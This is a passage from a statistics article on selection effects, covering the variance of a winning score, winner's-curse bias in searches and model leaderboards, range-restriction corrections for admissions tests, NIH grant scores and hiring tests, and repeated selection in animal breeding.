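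A selector who knows the targets of some items can run a better test. Answers known to be wrong all have the same target, so any differences in their scores are differences in error. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers above each score. A line that keeps steepening indicates lighter-than-exponential error, a straight line indicates exponential error, and a line that flattens indicates a heavy tail. The plot shows only the error among wrong answers, so the selector still has to check whether right answers have similar errors. It also doesn't cover scores higher than any in the sample.

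## When only the highest scorer is kept

A single accepted item has no spread in its score, but the winning score still varies from one search to the next. For example, developers who generate several answers with a language model and keep the highest-scoring one get a different winning score each time. If the scores are normally distributed, this variation shrinks as the number of candidates grows, even if a different candidate wins every time.

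### The highest of n normal scores

Suppose that n candidates have independent standard normal scores, and call the highest score M. The behaviour of M is easiest to derive if we convert each score to Y = ln(1/p), where p is the share of the whole population that scores higher. A score that only 1% of the population exceeds has a Y of 4.6. The chance that Y exceeds y is e^(−y), so Y follows an exponential distribution with mean 1.

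Boucheron and Thomas (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for order statistics*, use a result of the mathematician Alfréd Rényi about such values. Among n of them, the highest exceeds the second highest by 1 on average, the second exceeds the third by 1/2, and so on down to the lowest, which averages 1/n. These steps are independent and exponential, so each has a variance equal to its squared mean. Adding them up gives

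E[highest Y] = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

Var(highest Y) = 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² ≈ π²/6

By the earlier approximation a² ≈ 2 ln(1/p), a high normal score is roughly √(2Y). The slope of this curve is 1/√(2Y), so the same variation in Y produces less variation in the score as Y grows. At Y = ln n, the conversion gives

E[M] ≈ √(2 ln n)

Var(M) ≈ (π²/6)/(2 ln n) = π²/(12 ln n)

| Candidates n | Mean of M | √(2 ln n) | Standard deviation of M | π/√(12 ln n) |
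|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The formula for the spread is accurate even for ten candidates, but √(2 ln n) is still 0.4 too high for a million candidates. Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to hundreds of billions would halve the standard deviation.

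The highest score among ten candidates has a variance of 0.34 across searches, twice the variance of 0.17 within the top tenth of a large pool. One reason is that in 35% of searches, none of the ten candidates scores high enough to be in that top tenth. As selection becomes stricter, the ratio between the two variances approaches π²/6, or about 1.64.

As with a cut-off, the decline depends on the normal curve's thin tail. With exponential scores, the variance of the highest score rises from 1 for a single candidate towards 1.64 as candidates are added. Boucheron and Thomas also prove that, for any distribution, this variance is at most the average squared gap between the two highest scores. For normal scores and a large n, that bound is only about 21% above the true variance.

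### Searches that agree on a wrong value

*The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) shows that when repeated searches each keep only the highest score, they can agree closely on a wrong value. Suppose an analyst can estimate a fixed quantity, such as the effect of a treatment, in many ways. Each estimate averages 100 observations that have a standard deviation of 1, so it is right on average and has a standard deviation of 0.100. The analyst computes 2,981 independent estimates, which differ only in error because they all have the same target, and reports the highest.

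If the analyst repeats the whole search with new data, the reported value has a standard deviation of only about 0.033, but it is centred about 0.354 above the truth. This difference is the selection gap for a single winner. Two analysts who each ran the search would typically get results about 0.05 apart, compared with 0.14 if each had chosen an estimate in advance. The chance that they would select the same candidate is 1 in 2,981.

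Agreement between such searches does not show that they are accurate, because the largest of 2,981 errors is about the same size every time. Averaging ten of the reported values reduces the standard deviation to 0.010 but leaves the displacement at 0.354. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, which extends 0.196 on either side of the reported value, would almost never contain the true value.

*Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (Chatterjee, 2008) explains why rescoring the candidates is likely to change the winner when the highest score varies little. Suppose all the candidates are rescored so that their old and new scores have a correlation picked at random between 0 and 1. For normal scores, the variance of the highest score equals the average covariance between the scores of the old winner and the new one. If the candidates are independent and each score has variance 1, that covariance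 is 1 when the same candidate wins again and 0 otherwise. The variance of the highest score then equals the chance that the same candidate wins again, which is about 12% for 1,000 candidates.

Biau recommends recording which candidate each search selected, along with the number it produced. Searches that select different candidates but agree on the number are consistent with stable error, but the same result would occur if every candidate were accurate. Unusually small differences between studies are equally ambiguous, since precise and unbiased estimates produce them too.

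The example is extreme because each candidate has its own 100 observations, 298,100 in all. Biau presents it as a benchmark, not a realistic model of searching one dataset. With n candidates and m observations per candidate, the displacement is about √(2 ln n/m), so 2,981 candidates with 10,000 observations each would give only 0.035. Keeping the displacement near 0.4 with 1,000 observations each would require more than 10³⁴ independent candidates.

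### Selecting on a proxy for the reported estimate

In the example, the analyst selects on the same number that goes into the report. Often the selecting score is something else, such as how well a model fits the data. Let ρ now stand for the correlation between that score and the error in the reported estimate. Selection acts only on the part of the error that the score predicts, so the displacement is ρ times what it was. The formula for the target's variance under a cut-off applies here too, with Var(M) in place of k, so the estimate keeps this share of its usual variance:

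1 − ρ²(1 − Var(M))

As the number of candidates grows, Var(M) approaches zero and the share approaches 1 − ρ². For 2,981 candidates with 100 observations each, the results are:

| ρ | Displacement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.033 |
| 0.71 | 0.250 | 0.074 |
| 0.3 | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the reported estimates are too high by about one ordinary standard deviation. They vary almost as much as estimates chosen in advance, so checking for suspiciously close agreement would not reveal the problem.

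In the running example with 1,000 candidates, the variance of the winner's score is 12% of a random candidate's, but the variance of the winner's target value is 56% of a random candidate's. The winning score averages 4.58, with half coming from the target and half from error.

### Other ways of searching

An analyst may try candidates one at a time and report the first estimate that reaches a bar. That estimate has the same distribution as the score of an item accepted under a cut-off. With a true value of 0, a bar at 0.2 and 100 observations per candidate, it averages 0.237 and has a standard deviation of 0.034. The highest of 2,981 estimates varies about as much, but reaching the bar takes only 44 candidates on average. Biau shows that with more observations per candidate, the reported value converges to the bar, provided there are enough candidates to reach it. Analysts who used the same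 bar would then report nearly the same value because of the bar they chose.

An analyst who reports the result with the smallest two-sided p-value is choosing the estimate furthest from zero in either direction. If the true value is zero, the reported estimate is about 0.37 above or below it with equal probability, so two searches give opposite signs half the time, and repeating the search would expose the problem. But if the true value is even 0.1 above zero, almost every search gives a positive estimate, averaging about 0.45, and the results agree again.

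Different analyses of one dataset usually share much of their error, and selecting the highest estimate can't increase the shared part. If every pair of the 2,981 estimates correlates at 0.5, the displacement falls from 0.354 to 0.250 and the standard deviation rises from 0.033 to 0.074. The chance of selecting the same candidate twice is still 1 in 2,981.

Biau also considers analyses built from many yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include each of several variables. In this model, analyses that share most of their choices have similar errors. Twenty choices give about a million analyses, and the best has a displacement of 0.357 (standard deviation 0.060), compared with 0.49 for the best of a million independent estimates. Predicting the displacement well therefore requires knowing how closely the analyses' errors are related, as well as how many analyses there are.

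Leaderboards for language models show a milder version of the effect. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, with replacement. For each draw, they took the model that scored highest and measured how far that score exceeded the model's score on all 500 tasks. They then averaged these differences and scaled the average down to suit the full test.

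The two leaders tied at 79.2%, a score estimated to be 0.9 percentage points too high. Each had only about a 30% chance of coming first in a redraw. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

An overstatement of 0.9 points is about half the standard error of a 79.2% score on 500 tasks. If the 173 models were equally able and their scores independent, the overstatement would be nearly 5 points. The actual figure is much smaller because the models attempt the same tasks and only 13 are close enough to be in the leading group.

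### Checking the winner on fresh data

The usual remedy is to score the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it. In the example with 2,981 candidates, the new estimate would be right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.100. It would vary more than the winning score but be much more accurate. If the analyst keeps reusing the new data and choosing further analyses based on the results, the remedy gradually stops working.

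Xu and colleagues checked their correction on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. On average, the top score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

Fresh data removes the error from selection, but not a bias that the estimates already had. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) calls the assumption that estimates are unbiased "a very strong assumption". Many statistical models shrink their estimates to make them more stable. The resulting bias may be small on past data but grow when a new policy changes which cases the model is applied to.

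### Readers who know about the search

Candidates for the agrégation, a French competitive exam for teaching posts, draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer. If they choose well, the examiner sees the better of two possible performances. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) ask in *Strategic Sample Selection* when a result selected this way is more informative than a random one.

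In their basic model, as in the search among 2,981 estimates, each result is the same unknown quantity plus independent noise. In their model, though, the evaluator knows how many results there were to choose from. Someone who knew that the analyst had reported the highest of 2,981 estimates could subtract 0.354 to get a value that would be right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.033. An estimate chosen in advance would need about nine times as many observations to be as precise.

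The two findings are compatible because, with normal noise, the search adds a nearly constant amount to the result. Readers who know about the search can subtract that amount and benefit from the reduced variation. Otherwise, they mistake it for part of the answer. Biau describes a similar correction, which requires knowing the set of candidates and how their errors are related.

Whether selection helps an informed evaluator depends on the noise. If F(x) is the probability that one noise value is below x, the highest of n values is below x with probability F(x)ⁿ. Di Tillio and colleagues assume a log-concave noise density and prove that more candidates always make the highest result more informative if and only if −ln F is log-concave. Normal noise meets this condition. With Gumbel noise, F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), the number of candidates makes no difference, because raising F to the power n only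 shifts the distribution by ln n. With exponential noise, more candidates make the highest result less informative. With ten candidates, its variance is 1.55 times that of a randomly chosen result.

Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether an unknown quantity is 0 or 1 from results with standard normal noise. With one random result and a threshold that mistakes 5% of 0s for 1s, the evaluator mistakes 74% of 1s for 0s. With the highest of ten results and a threshold adjusted to keep the first error rate at 5%, the second falls to 55%.

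*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026) extends the analysis to the second highest result, the third highest and so on. Adding a candidate makes the result at every such rank less informative only if the noise follows an exponential distribution, of any scale. With Gumbel noise, adding a candidate leaves the highest result equally informative but makes the lower-ranked results more informative.

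The benefit depends on knowing roughly how many candidates there were. If the analyst tried 2,981 estimates but a reader believes it was 1,000, the reader subtracts 0.324, and the remaining bias of 0.030 does little harm. A reader who guesses 100 subtracts only 0.251, and the remaining bias of 0.103 removes the advantage over an estimate chosen in advance. Di Tillio and colleagues note that an evaluator who doesn't suspect selection can gain or lose when it is mild, but accepts everything when the number of candidates becomes very large.

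The result also does not justify discarding data, because it compares the highest estimate with a single random one, not with all of them. In the independent example, the average of all 2,981 estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.002 and no displacement.

A fixed bar doesn't have the same advantage. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, with normal noise, a result known to have cleared a fixed bar is less informative than a random one. When the truth rises from 0 to 0.1, the highest of 2,981 estimates also rises by 0.1 on average, but the first estimate to reach a bar at 0.2 rises only from an average of 0.237 to 0.253. The same thing happens when every score is inflated under a fixed bar. For a small change in the truth, the average accepted estimate changes by k times as much, where k is the share of variance that remains after selection. The number of candidates the analyst tried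 would be more informative about the truth, since it averages 44 if the truth is 0 and about 6 if it is 0.1.

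## Judging a score by the items it accepted

Selectors usually learn only how accepted candidates turned out. A college, for example, has grades only for the students it enrolled. If it checks its admissions test against those grades, it gets the correlation among enrolled students, which can be low even when the test would predict grades well across all applicants.

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) recounts an example from the psychologist Robert Thorndike's work on pilot selection. Scores on his screening test correlated at 0.64 with completing pilot training, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. An air force that had trained only those applicants might have decided that the test was nearly useless and dropped it.

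### Undoing the restriction

Karl Pearson identified the effect in 1903, according to *The effect of range restriction on personnel selection*, and statisticians have corrected for it ever since. Thorndike later distinguished several cases. The standard one, Case 2, applies when the selector chose on the score itself. Personality Project's *rangeCorrection* gives the formula in terms of standard deviations. With r for the correlation among accepted items and k for the remaining variance share, it becomes

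ρ = (r/√k)/√(1 − r² + r²/k)

This is the earlier formula for the restricted correlation, solved for ρ. The logic is easier to see in another form:

ρ²/(1 − ρ²) = (1/k) × r²/(1 − r²)

Each side is the ratio of the variance that the score explains to the variance that it doesn't. Selection multiplies the explained variance by k and doesn't change the unexplained variance, so dividing the ratio after selection by k gives the original ratio.

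In the running example, the correlation among the top 10% is 0.38, so r²/(1 − r²) is about 0.17. Since k is also about 0.17, the corrected ratio is 1. The score therefore explains half the variance among all candidates, and ρ is 0.71.

The selector needs the standard deviation of all candidates' scores, including the rejected candidates', to find k. The correction also doesn't remove the uncertainty from a small sample. With 100 accepted items from the running example, a 95% interval for the observed correlation would run from about 0.20 to 0.54. After correction, it would run from about 0.44 to 0.84.

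### How the correction can mislead

*Direct Selection* derives the Case 2 correction for a score and an outcome that have a straight-line relationship, with the same scatter around the line at every score. The correction also requires that the selector used only that score.

The accepted items can't show whether the relationship between score and target stays linear below the bar. If the expected target in the running example rose with the score only above the bar and was flat below it, the accepted items would look the same as before. The correction would still give 0.71, but the true correlation among all candidates would be about 0.10. If the target instead rose up to the bar and then levelled off, the correlation among the accepted items would be zero and would stay zero after correction, even though the score would be good at identifying weak candidates.

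Thorndike's pilots show that the formula can be wrong when the outcome is pass–fail. If 13% of candidates with normal scores are accepted, k is about 0.19, and a correlation of 0.64 should fall to about 0.34. The reported correlation was 0.18, and correcting it with the formula gives only 0.39. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with constant scatter. Neither holds here, because the chance of passing levels off as it nears 100%, and results vary little where almost everyone passes. If flying ability were normally distributed and half of all applicants could pass, the correlation would fall from 0.64 to roughly 0.1.

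Selecting on other information as well can lower the correlation even further. Suppose an employer adds a test score to an interview rating and hires the top 10% by the total. The two measures are independent and equally variable, and each correlates at 0.5 with job performance. Among the people hired, the test's correlation with performance is only 0.14, because those with low test scores needed high interview ratings to be hired. The test scores of everyone hired keep 58% of the original variance, so the Case 2 correction raises the correlation only to 0.19.

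The correction can also give too high a correlation. If the employer had hired people for reasons unrelated to either the test or their performance, the correlation among those hired would still be 0.5. An analyst who knew only that the employer hired 10% of applicants, and assumed that the employer had chosen them by their test scores, would wrongly raise it to 0.81.

Other formulas apply when items are selected on a third variable. When the unselected group's standard deviation is missing, *Indirect Selection* shows how to estimate the narrowing from the score's reliability in the selected and unselected groups. These formulas still assume linear relationships with constant scatter around the line.

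### Admissions tests and later grades

Colleges narrow the range of their students' test scores less than you would expect from their offer rates. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes SAT data from 174 colleges and universities, which made offers to 62% of applicants on average. If they had made offers based on SAT scores alone and every student with an offer had accepted, the applicants' standard deviation would have been 1.54 times that of enrolled students. The actual ratio averaged 1.2.

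This difference affects the corrected correlation. If SAT scores correlate at 0.35 with grades among a college's students, correcting with a ratio of 1.2 raises the correlation to 0.41, while a ratio of 1.54 raises it to 0.50.

With a ratio of 1.2, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.53. Narrowing alone therefore can't explain a correlation near zero at a typical college in this group, though it could lower the correlation much more at a very selective one. Colleges may have admitted low-scoring students because of their essays or school grades, as in the example of the test and the interview. Strong students may also choose harder courses, which would weaken the link between scores and grades even without selection.

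LSAC's average correlation of 0.60 between LSAT scores and first-year law school grades is an estimate for applicants, so it depends on assumptions about the many who never earned grades at the school in question. The psychology department that ignored GRE scores when admitting doctoral students didn't need such assumptions, but it had only 138 enrolled students to study.

### Peer review and the output of research grants

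The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives a percentile score to most grant applications it reviews closely, and lower scores are better. Researchers disagree about how well these scores predict what the funded projects produce.

Li and Agha (2015) analysed more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that grants scored one standard deviation worse than the funded average led to 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer high-impact publications.

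Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. They argued that this range mattered most because NIH institutes seldom funded applications with worse scores any more. Scores in this range explained less than 1% of the variation in productivity (r² = 0.0078). Grants in the more-cited half had an average percentile of 9.2, compared with 9.9 for the rest. When a grant from each half was paired at random, the more-cited one had the better score only about 54% of the time.

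Narrowing could account for much of this weak correlation. The accepted applications' scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentile points, compared with 28.9 for percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. Applying the Case 2 correction to the observed correlation of 0.09 gives about 0.42 among all applications.

That figure is probably too high, because it depends on extending the line far beyond the data. Fang and colleagues found that grants produced 0.132 fewer publications on average for each percentile point worse they scored. At that rate, an application 50 points worse would produce 6.6 fewer publications, but the median grant produced only six. If productivity were instead linear in a normally distributed score underlying the percentiles, the corrected correlation would be about 0.19, less than half the earlier figure.

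The slope also makes the scores look more useful than the correlation does. Each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so a grant scored at 5 had about 96 more citations on average than one scored at 15. The median grant had about 128. Citation counts vary so much that a 96-citation difference explains almost none of the variation. Grants scored at 2 or better account for part of the slope, since Fang and colleagues found little difference between neighbouring scores from 3 to 20.

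Some of the link between scores and citations may not come from reviewers' judgement. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while funding became more competitive, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Fame could also bring an applicant both a top score and more citations.

Institutes sometimes fund applications out of score order, which may also weaken the link between score and output. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH office that manages most of these reviews, examined 39,337 new applications from 2007 and 2008. Institutes funded about 95% of applications scored in the best tenth, 57% of those between the 15th and 20th percentiles, and about 3% of those between the 35th and 40th. About 15% of the funded applications would not have been funded on scores alone. Staff chose these exceptions because they looked promising, and often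 negotiated changes before funding them. The weak scorers that received funding were therefore better than typical weak scorers, which flattens the relationship between score and output.

The institutes also made deeper cuts to the budgets and durations of projects with worse scores, which could make the relationship steeper. Lindner and Nakamura reject citations as a measure of scientific impact, partly because scientists often cite papers for their persuasive value.

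Studies of smaller samples found no correlation. *Research Funding* cites one study of more than 400 renewal applications and another of 1,492 grants. If the true correlation were 0.09, a study of 400 applications would fail to detect it more than half the time.

Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and let a lottery or programme priorities decide among them. The lottery would replace ranking only within the range they studied, so range restriction isn't an objection to their proposal. The average differences in citations are a better objection, if citations measure something worth funding. A weak correlation in the top fifth doesn't justify a lottery among all applicants, but Fang and colleagues didn't propose one.

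### The dispute over hiring tests

In personnel selection, researchers define a selection method's validity as its correlation with job performance. For decades, the best-known estimates came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which drew on meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others). The summary listed a validity of 0.51 for tests of general cognitive ability.

Sackett and colleagues argued that many of these meta-analyses had corrected too much for range restriction. In some of the pooled studies, called *predictive*, researchers tested applicants and later measured the performance of those hired. In about 80%, called *concurrent*, they tested people who already had the job. Only studies of applicants can compare the spread of scores before and after hiring, so meta-analysts took the ratio of the two spreads from a few of those and applied it to all the studies.

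Employers have rarely hired their current employees using the test that researchers want to evaluate. Hiring on another measure narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that the two measures correlate, and Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above about 0.50 between different types of selection method. If an employer hires the top 30% of applicants on a measure that correlates at 0.50 with the test, the standard deviation of test scores is only 10% lower among those hired than among all applicants. It would be 48% lower if the employer had hired on the test itself.

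One European meta-analysis shows the effect of the old practice. It found an average observed validity of 0.29 for cognitive ability tests, which rose to 0.40 after correction for unreliable performance ratings. The correction for range restriction, which took the applicants' standard deviation to be 1.61 times the employees', then raised it to 0.62. Yet 78% of the studies were of current employees.

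Sackett and colleagues removed corrections that they considered unfounded, and brought in newer data for some methods:

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

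For cognitive ability, Hunter's original estimate was 0.36 before the correction for range restriction, so removing that correction accounts for 0.15 of the fall. The other 0.05 comes from including more kinds of jobs and more studies.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues later pointed out in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) that employers often combine several methods. Across all combinations of five common methods, average validity fell only from 0.51 to 0.47.

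Critics replied that the range of employees' scores could be much narrower than Sackett and colleagues supposed. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the advice against correcting concurrent studies for this narrowing and described settings where it would be large. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* argued that employers have long considered ability important, so they could well have used it to hire the people in these studies. Others noted that predictive and concurrent studies find similar validities, and inferred that the range of scores is similarly narrow in both.

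Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, answered the last point with figures from a 1984 meta-analysis. Cognitive tests had an average observed validity of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where employers hadn't used the test to hire, and 0.26 in predictive studies where they had. If narrowing alone explained the fall from 0.30 to 0.26, the ratio of standard deviations would be only about 1.17. The averages come from different sets of studies, so other differences between them could have hidden or exaggerated the effect.

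Sackett and colleagues also re-examined the data behind the figure of 0.51, which came from a test battery of the US Employment Service. Hunter had no applicant data, so he pooled employees from many jobs to stand in for applicants. He estimated that employees in a typical job had 67% of the applicants' standard deviation. A later reanalysis of the same studies gave an estimate of 77%. Sackett and colleagues adjusted for applicants to one job varying less than workers in general, and estimated 86%. In a newer set of similar studies, the estimated applicant standard deviation was only 6% larger than the employees'.

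The critics are right that an uncorrected estimate is too low, but the error appears to be small. If employees had 86% of the applicants' standard deviation, correction would raise an estimate of 0.31 to about 0.35. Even Hunter's figure of 67% would raise it only to 0.44.

Newer data make the old figure of 0.51 harder to defend. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average observed validity was 0.16, or 0.22 after correcting for unreliable ratings and for range restriction in the predictive studies. If ratings have a reliability of 0.60, correcting the observed 0.16 to 0.51 would require employers to have hired roughly the top 3% of applicants on the test alone.

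Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability validity*, identified another source of overcorrection, which is comparing employees with national norms rather than with recent local applicants. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) tested more directly whether correction overstates validity, using samples of 2,942 and 2,880 consumers from two large financial institutions. The same assessment was about equally valid for existing consumers and for applicants whose range had not been restricted, so a correction would probably have overstated its validity. However, the study examined personality assessments outside hiring, so it provides little evidence about ability tests.

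The choice of outcome can matter more than the correction for range restriction. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites US Army research in which ability correlated at 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, both after correction. The revised estimates mostly concern supervisors' ratings, so an employer who cares about technical skill could reasonably give ability tests more weight than a validity of 0.22 or 0.31 implies.

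Several of the critics joined Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), which supports continued use of the tests in hiring and admissions. But Schoen's *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions* (2023) called it dubious to use corrected validities for selection at all. An employer choosing a test needs to know how well it works on applicants, though, and the uncorrected correlation among employees doesn't measure that either.

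### Getting outcomes from below the bar

A selector can avoid the correction by observing some candidates that the score would have rejected. Accepting a few of them at random is the most informative way to do this. Lindner and Nakamura concluded that a proper test of NIH peer review would require funding projects chosen at random from the entire range of applications.

A small random group can be enough to show that a score predicts the target. Suppose the selector in the running example has 1,000 candidates and 100 places, and fills ten of the places by lottery from candidates outside the top 90. This lowers the accepted group's average target value from 1.24 to about 1.14. The top 90 average 1.4 higher than the lottery winners, with a standard error of about 0.3, so ten random acceptances would usually reveal a clear difference. Estimating the correlation across the full range takes more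 random acceptances, and the selector must also weight each of them to represent the many similar candidates who were not accepted.

Randomising only within a shortlist avoids funding proposals that seem unsuitable, but it provides less information. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery to choose among proposals for its Explorer Grants. If funders running such a lottery also recorded reviewers' scores, they could measure how well the scores predict results among eligible proposals, but not whether the proposals ruled out beforehand would have done worse. The NIH's exceptions aren't a random sample, because staff picked them for their promise.

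Rejected candidates are easier to follow up when their outcomes exist despite the rejection. An examiner can mark rejected answers later, and a college can ask where its rejected applicants went and how they did. But acceptance may itself change the outcome. A grant pays for the research that leads to publications, so rejected applicants may publish less even if their proposals were just as good. Grades from different colleges aren't directly comparable, and the applicants who can be traced may not be typical of those rejected.

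Comparing candidates just above and just below the bar helps isolate the effect of acceptance. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a jump in outcomes at the bar measures that effect for candidates near it. For example, it could show whether a place at a selective school raises the grades of students who barely qualify. The comparison fails if candidates or graders can push scores over the bar. An unusually large number of scores just above the bar may be a sign of this.

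This design is poorly suited to measuring how well the score predicts the target. Among candidates within a tenth of a standard deviation of the bar, score and target in the running example would have a correlation of only about 0.06. The slope would still be one half, but it would take about 5,000 of these candidates to estimate it as precisely as 100 items from the top tenth would. A jump of zero at the bar would mean only that acceptance itself made no difference to those candidates, so it would not be evidence against the score.

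## Selecting again on the same score

The low correlation among accepted items shows how little a second cut on the same score will gain, though it is a poor measure of how well the score sorts the whole pool. In the running example, the first 10% cut raises the average target by 1.24, and a second 10% cut adds only 0.64.

### Why the second cut gains less

Animal breeders break the gain from selection into three factors. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, gives the formula as

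gain in target = intensity × accuracy × standard deviation of the target

The intensity is the rise in the average score, in standard deviations of the current candidates' scores, and the accuracy is the correlation between score and target among those candidates. For the two cuts in the running example, this gives

first cut: 1.755 × 0.71 × 1 ≈ 1.24

second cut: 2.21 × 0.38 × 0.76 ≈ 0.64

By the second cut, the correlation between score and target has nearly halved, and the target's standard deviation has fallen by about a quarter. The selection intensity is higher than at the first cut, although both cuts accept a tenth of the items. Scores that survive the first cut cluster just above the cutoff and have a long upper tail, so their top tenth is more standard deviations above their mean than the top tenth of a normal distribution would be. A selector who used the normal-distribution value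 of 1.755 would predict a second gain of only 0.51.

For the score, the accuracy is 1, so its gain is the intensity times the remaining spread, 2.213 × 0.582, or about 1.29 points. Half of that gain is in the target, as in the first cut.

### A second score with new error

Suppose instead that the accepted candidates take a new test, with score U₂ = V + X₂, where X₂ has variance 1 and is independent of both the target and the first error. Because the target still has 58% of its original variance, the new scores have a variance of 1.58. They account for about 37% of the variance in the target among these candidates, compared with 14% for the old scores.

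A 10% cut on the new score alone would add 0.83, calculated from the joint normal distribution of the two scores. This calculation allows for the slight upward skew in the accepted candidates' targets. If those targets were normally distributed, the gain would be 1.755 × 0.58/√1.58, or about 0.82.

Ranking the finalists by the sum of the two scores works better still, because a candidate's expected target given both scores is (U + U₂)/3. This adds 0.93. A perfect measure of the target would add 1.36, more than the first cut did.

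Testing only the finalists a second time gives almost the same quality as testing everyone twice. When the second cut uses the sum, the accepted 1% of the pool have an average target of 2.17. Accepting the top 1% by the sum after testing everyone twice would raise the average to 2.18, but would require ten times as many second tests.

The new test can be less accurate than the old one. If its error variance is about 2.06, twice that of the old test, selecting among the finalists on the new score alone gains as much as a second cut on the old score. In the whole pool, such a test would correlate with the target at only 0.57.

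### Which errors a second look removes

These gains depend on the second score having new error, which many repeat assessments don't provide. Adding up the marks on an exam script again only corrects clerical mistakes. If there were none, every candidate keeps the same score and the selector learns nothing.

A second examiner who marks the same script replaces the first examiner's error with new error. The script still reflects the candidate's bad night and luck with the questions. A new sitting with new questions replaces those too, but it doesn't remove an advantage that a candidate would have on every test of that kind, such as coaching in exam technique. To remove that, the selector has to measure something else, perhaps a piece of coursework. Coursework has its own errors, and some may have the same cause, since a family that pays for an exam tutor may also pay for help with the coursework.

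To see what shared error does, we split the error in each score into a part C, common to both scores, and a part that is new each time. The total error variance stays at 1. The selector accepts the top 10% on the first score, then the top 10% of those on the second score alone.

| Share of error variance in common | Correlation of the two scores, whole pool | Average second score after the first cut | Gain in target from the second cut |
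|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| Half | 0.75 | 1.86 | 0.69 |
| All | 1.00 | 2.48 | 0.64 |

After the first cut, the candidates' average target value is 1.24 in all three cases. When the two tests have independent errors, the candidates' average score falls from 2.48 on the first test to 1.24 on the second, which matches their true average. When half the error variance is shared by the two tests, the average score falls only to 1.86, so the second test still overstates their ability by an average of 0.62 points.

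The table also shows why close agreement between two scores is weak evidence that either is accurate. The more error they share, the better they agree and the less the second one adds. A selector who chooses the second score for its agreement with the first could easily miss the most useful one.

Repeating the measurement doesn't remove the error that all the scores share, C. The average of a very large number of scores approaches V + C, so the selector chooses on C as well as on V. If half the error variance is shared, the top 1% by this average have an average target value of 2.18, compared with 2.67 if none is shared.

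### Selection over generations

Breeders select repeatedly, but from new animals each time. Their simplest proxy for an animal's breeding value is its own trait, such as its milk yield, which also depends on feed, weather and luck. The *heritability* is the share of the trait's variance that comes from breeding values. It corresponds to ρ², so it is one half in the running example.

Bulmer (1974), in *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability*, restates and extends a result he published in 1971. When a trait depends on very many genes, each with a tiny effect, selection lowers its genetic variance quickly but only temporarily. Selection changes how the gene variants combine but hardly changes their frequencies. Among the selected parents, the effects of different genes tend to offset each other, for the same reason that target and error do.

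The review *Emerging issues in genomic selection* illustrates the effect with two genes. The four combinations ab, aB, Ab and AB start out equally common, and selection favours A and B. If the combinations' relative fitnesses are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, their frequencies after selection are 12.5%, 25%, 25% and 37.5%. A and B now each have a frequency of 62.5%. AB has risen from 25% to 37.5%, but it would be at 39.1% if the two genes were independent. Geneticists call such an association between genes *linkage disequilibrium*.

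Reproduction undoes part of this. In the account that Dekkers gives, an offspring's breeding value is the average of its parents' values plus a random deviation, which depends on which half of its genes each parent happens to pass on. Averaging two unrelated parents halves the variance. The random deviation has half the variance of the original, unselected population, and selecting the parents doesn't change it. If A₀ is the original variance of breeding values, Aₜ the variance in generation t and ρₜ² the heritability in that generation, then

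Aₜ₊₁ = ½Aₜ[1 − ρₜ²(1 − k)] + ½A₀

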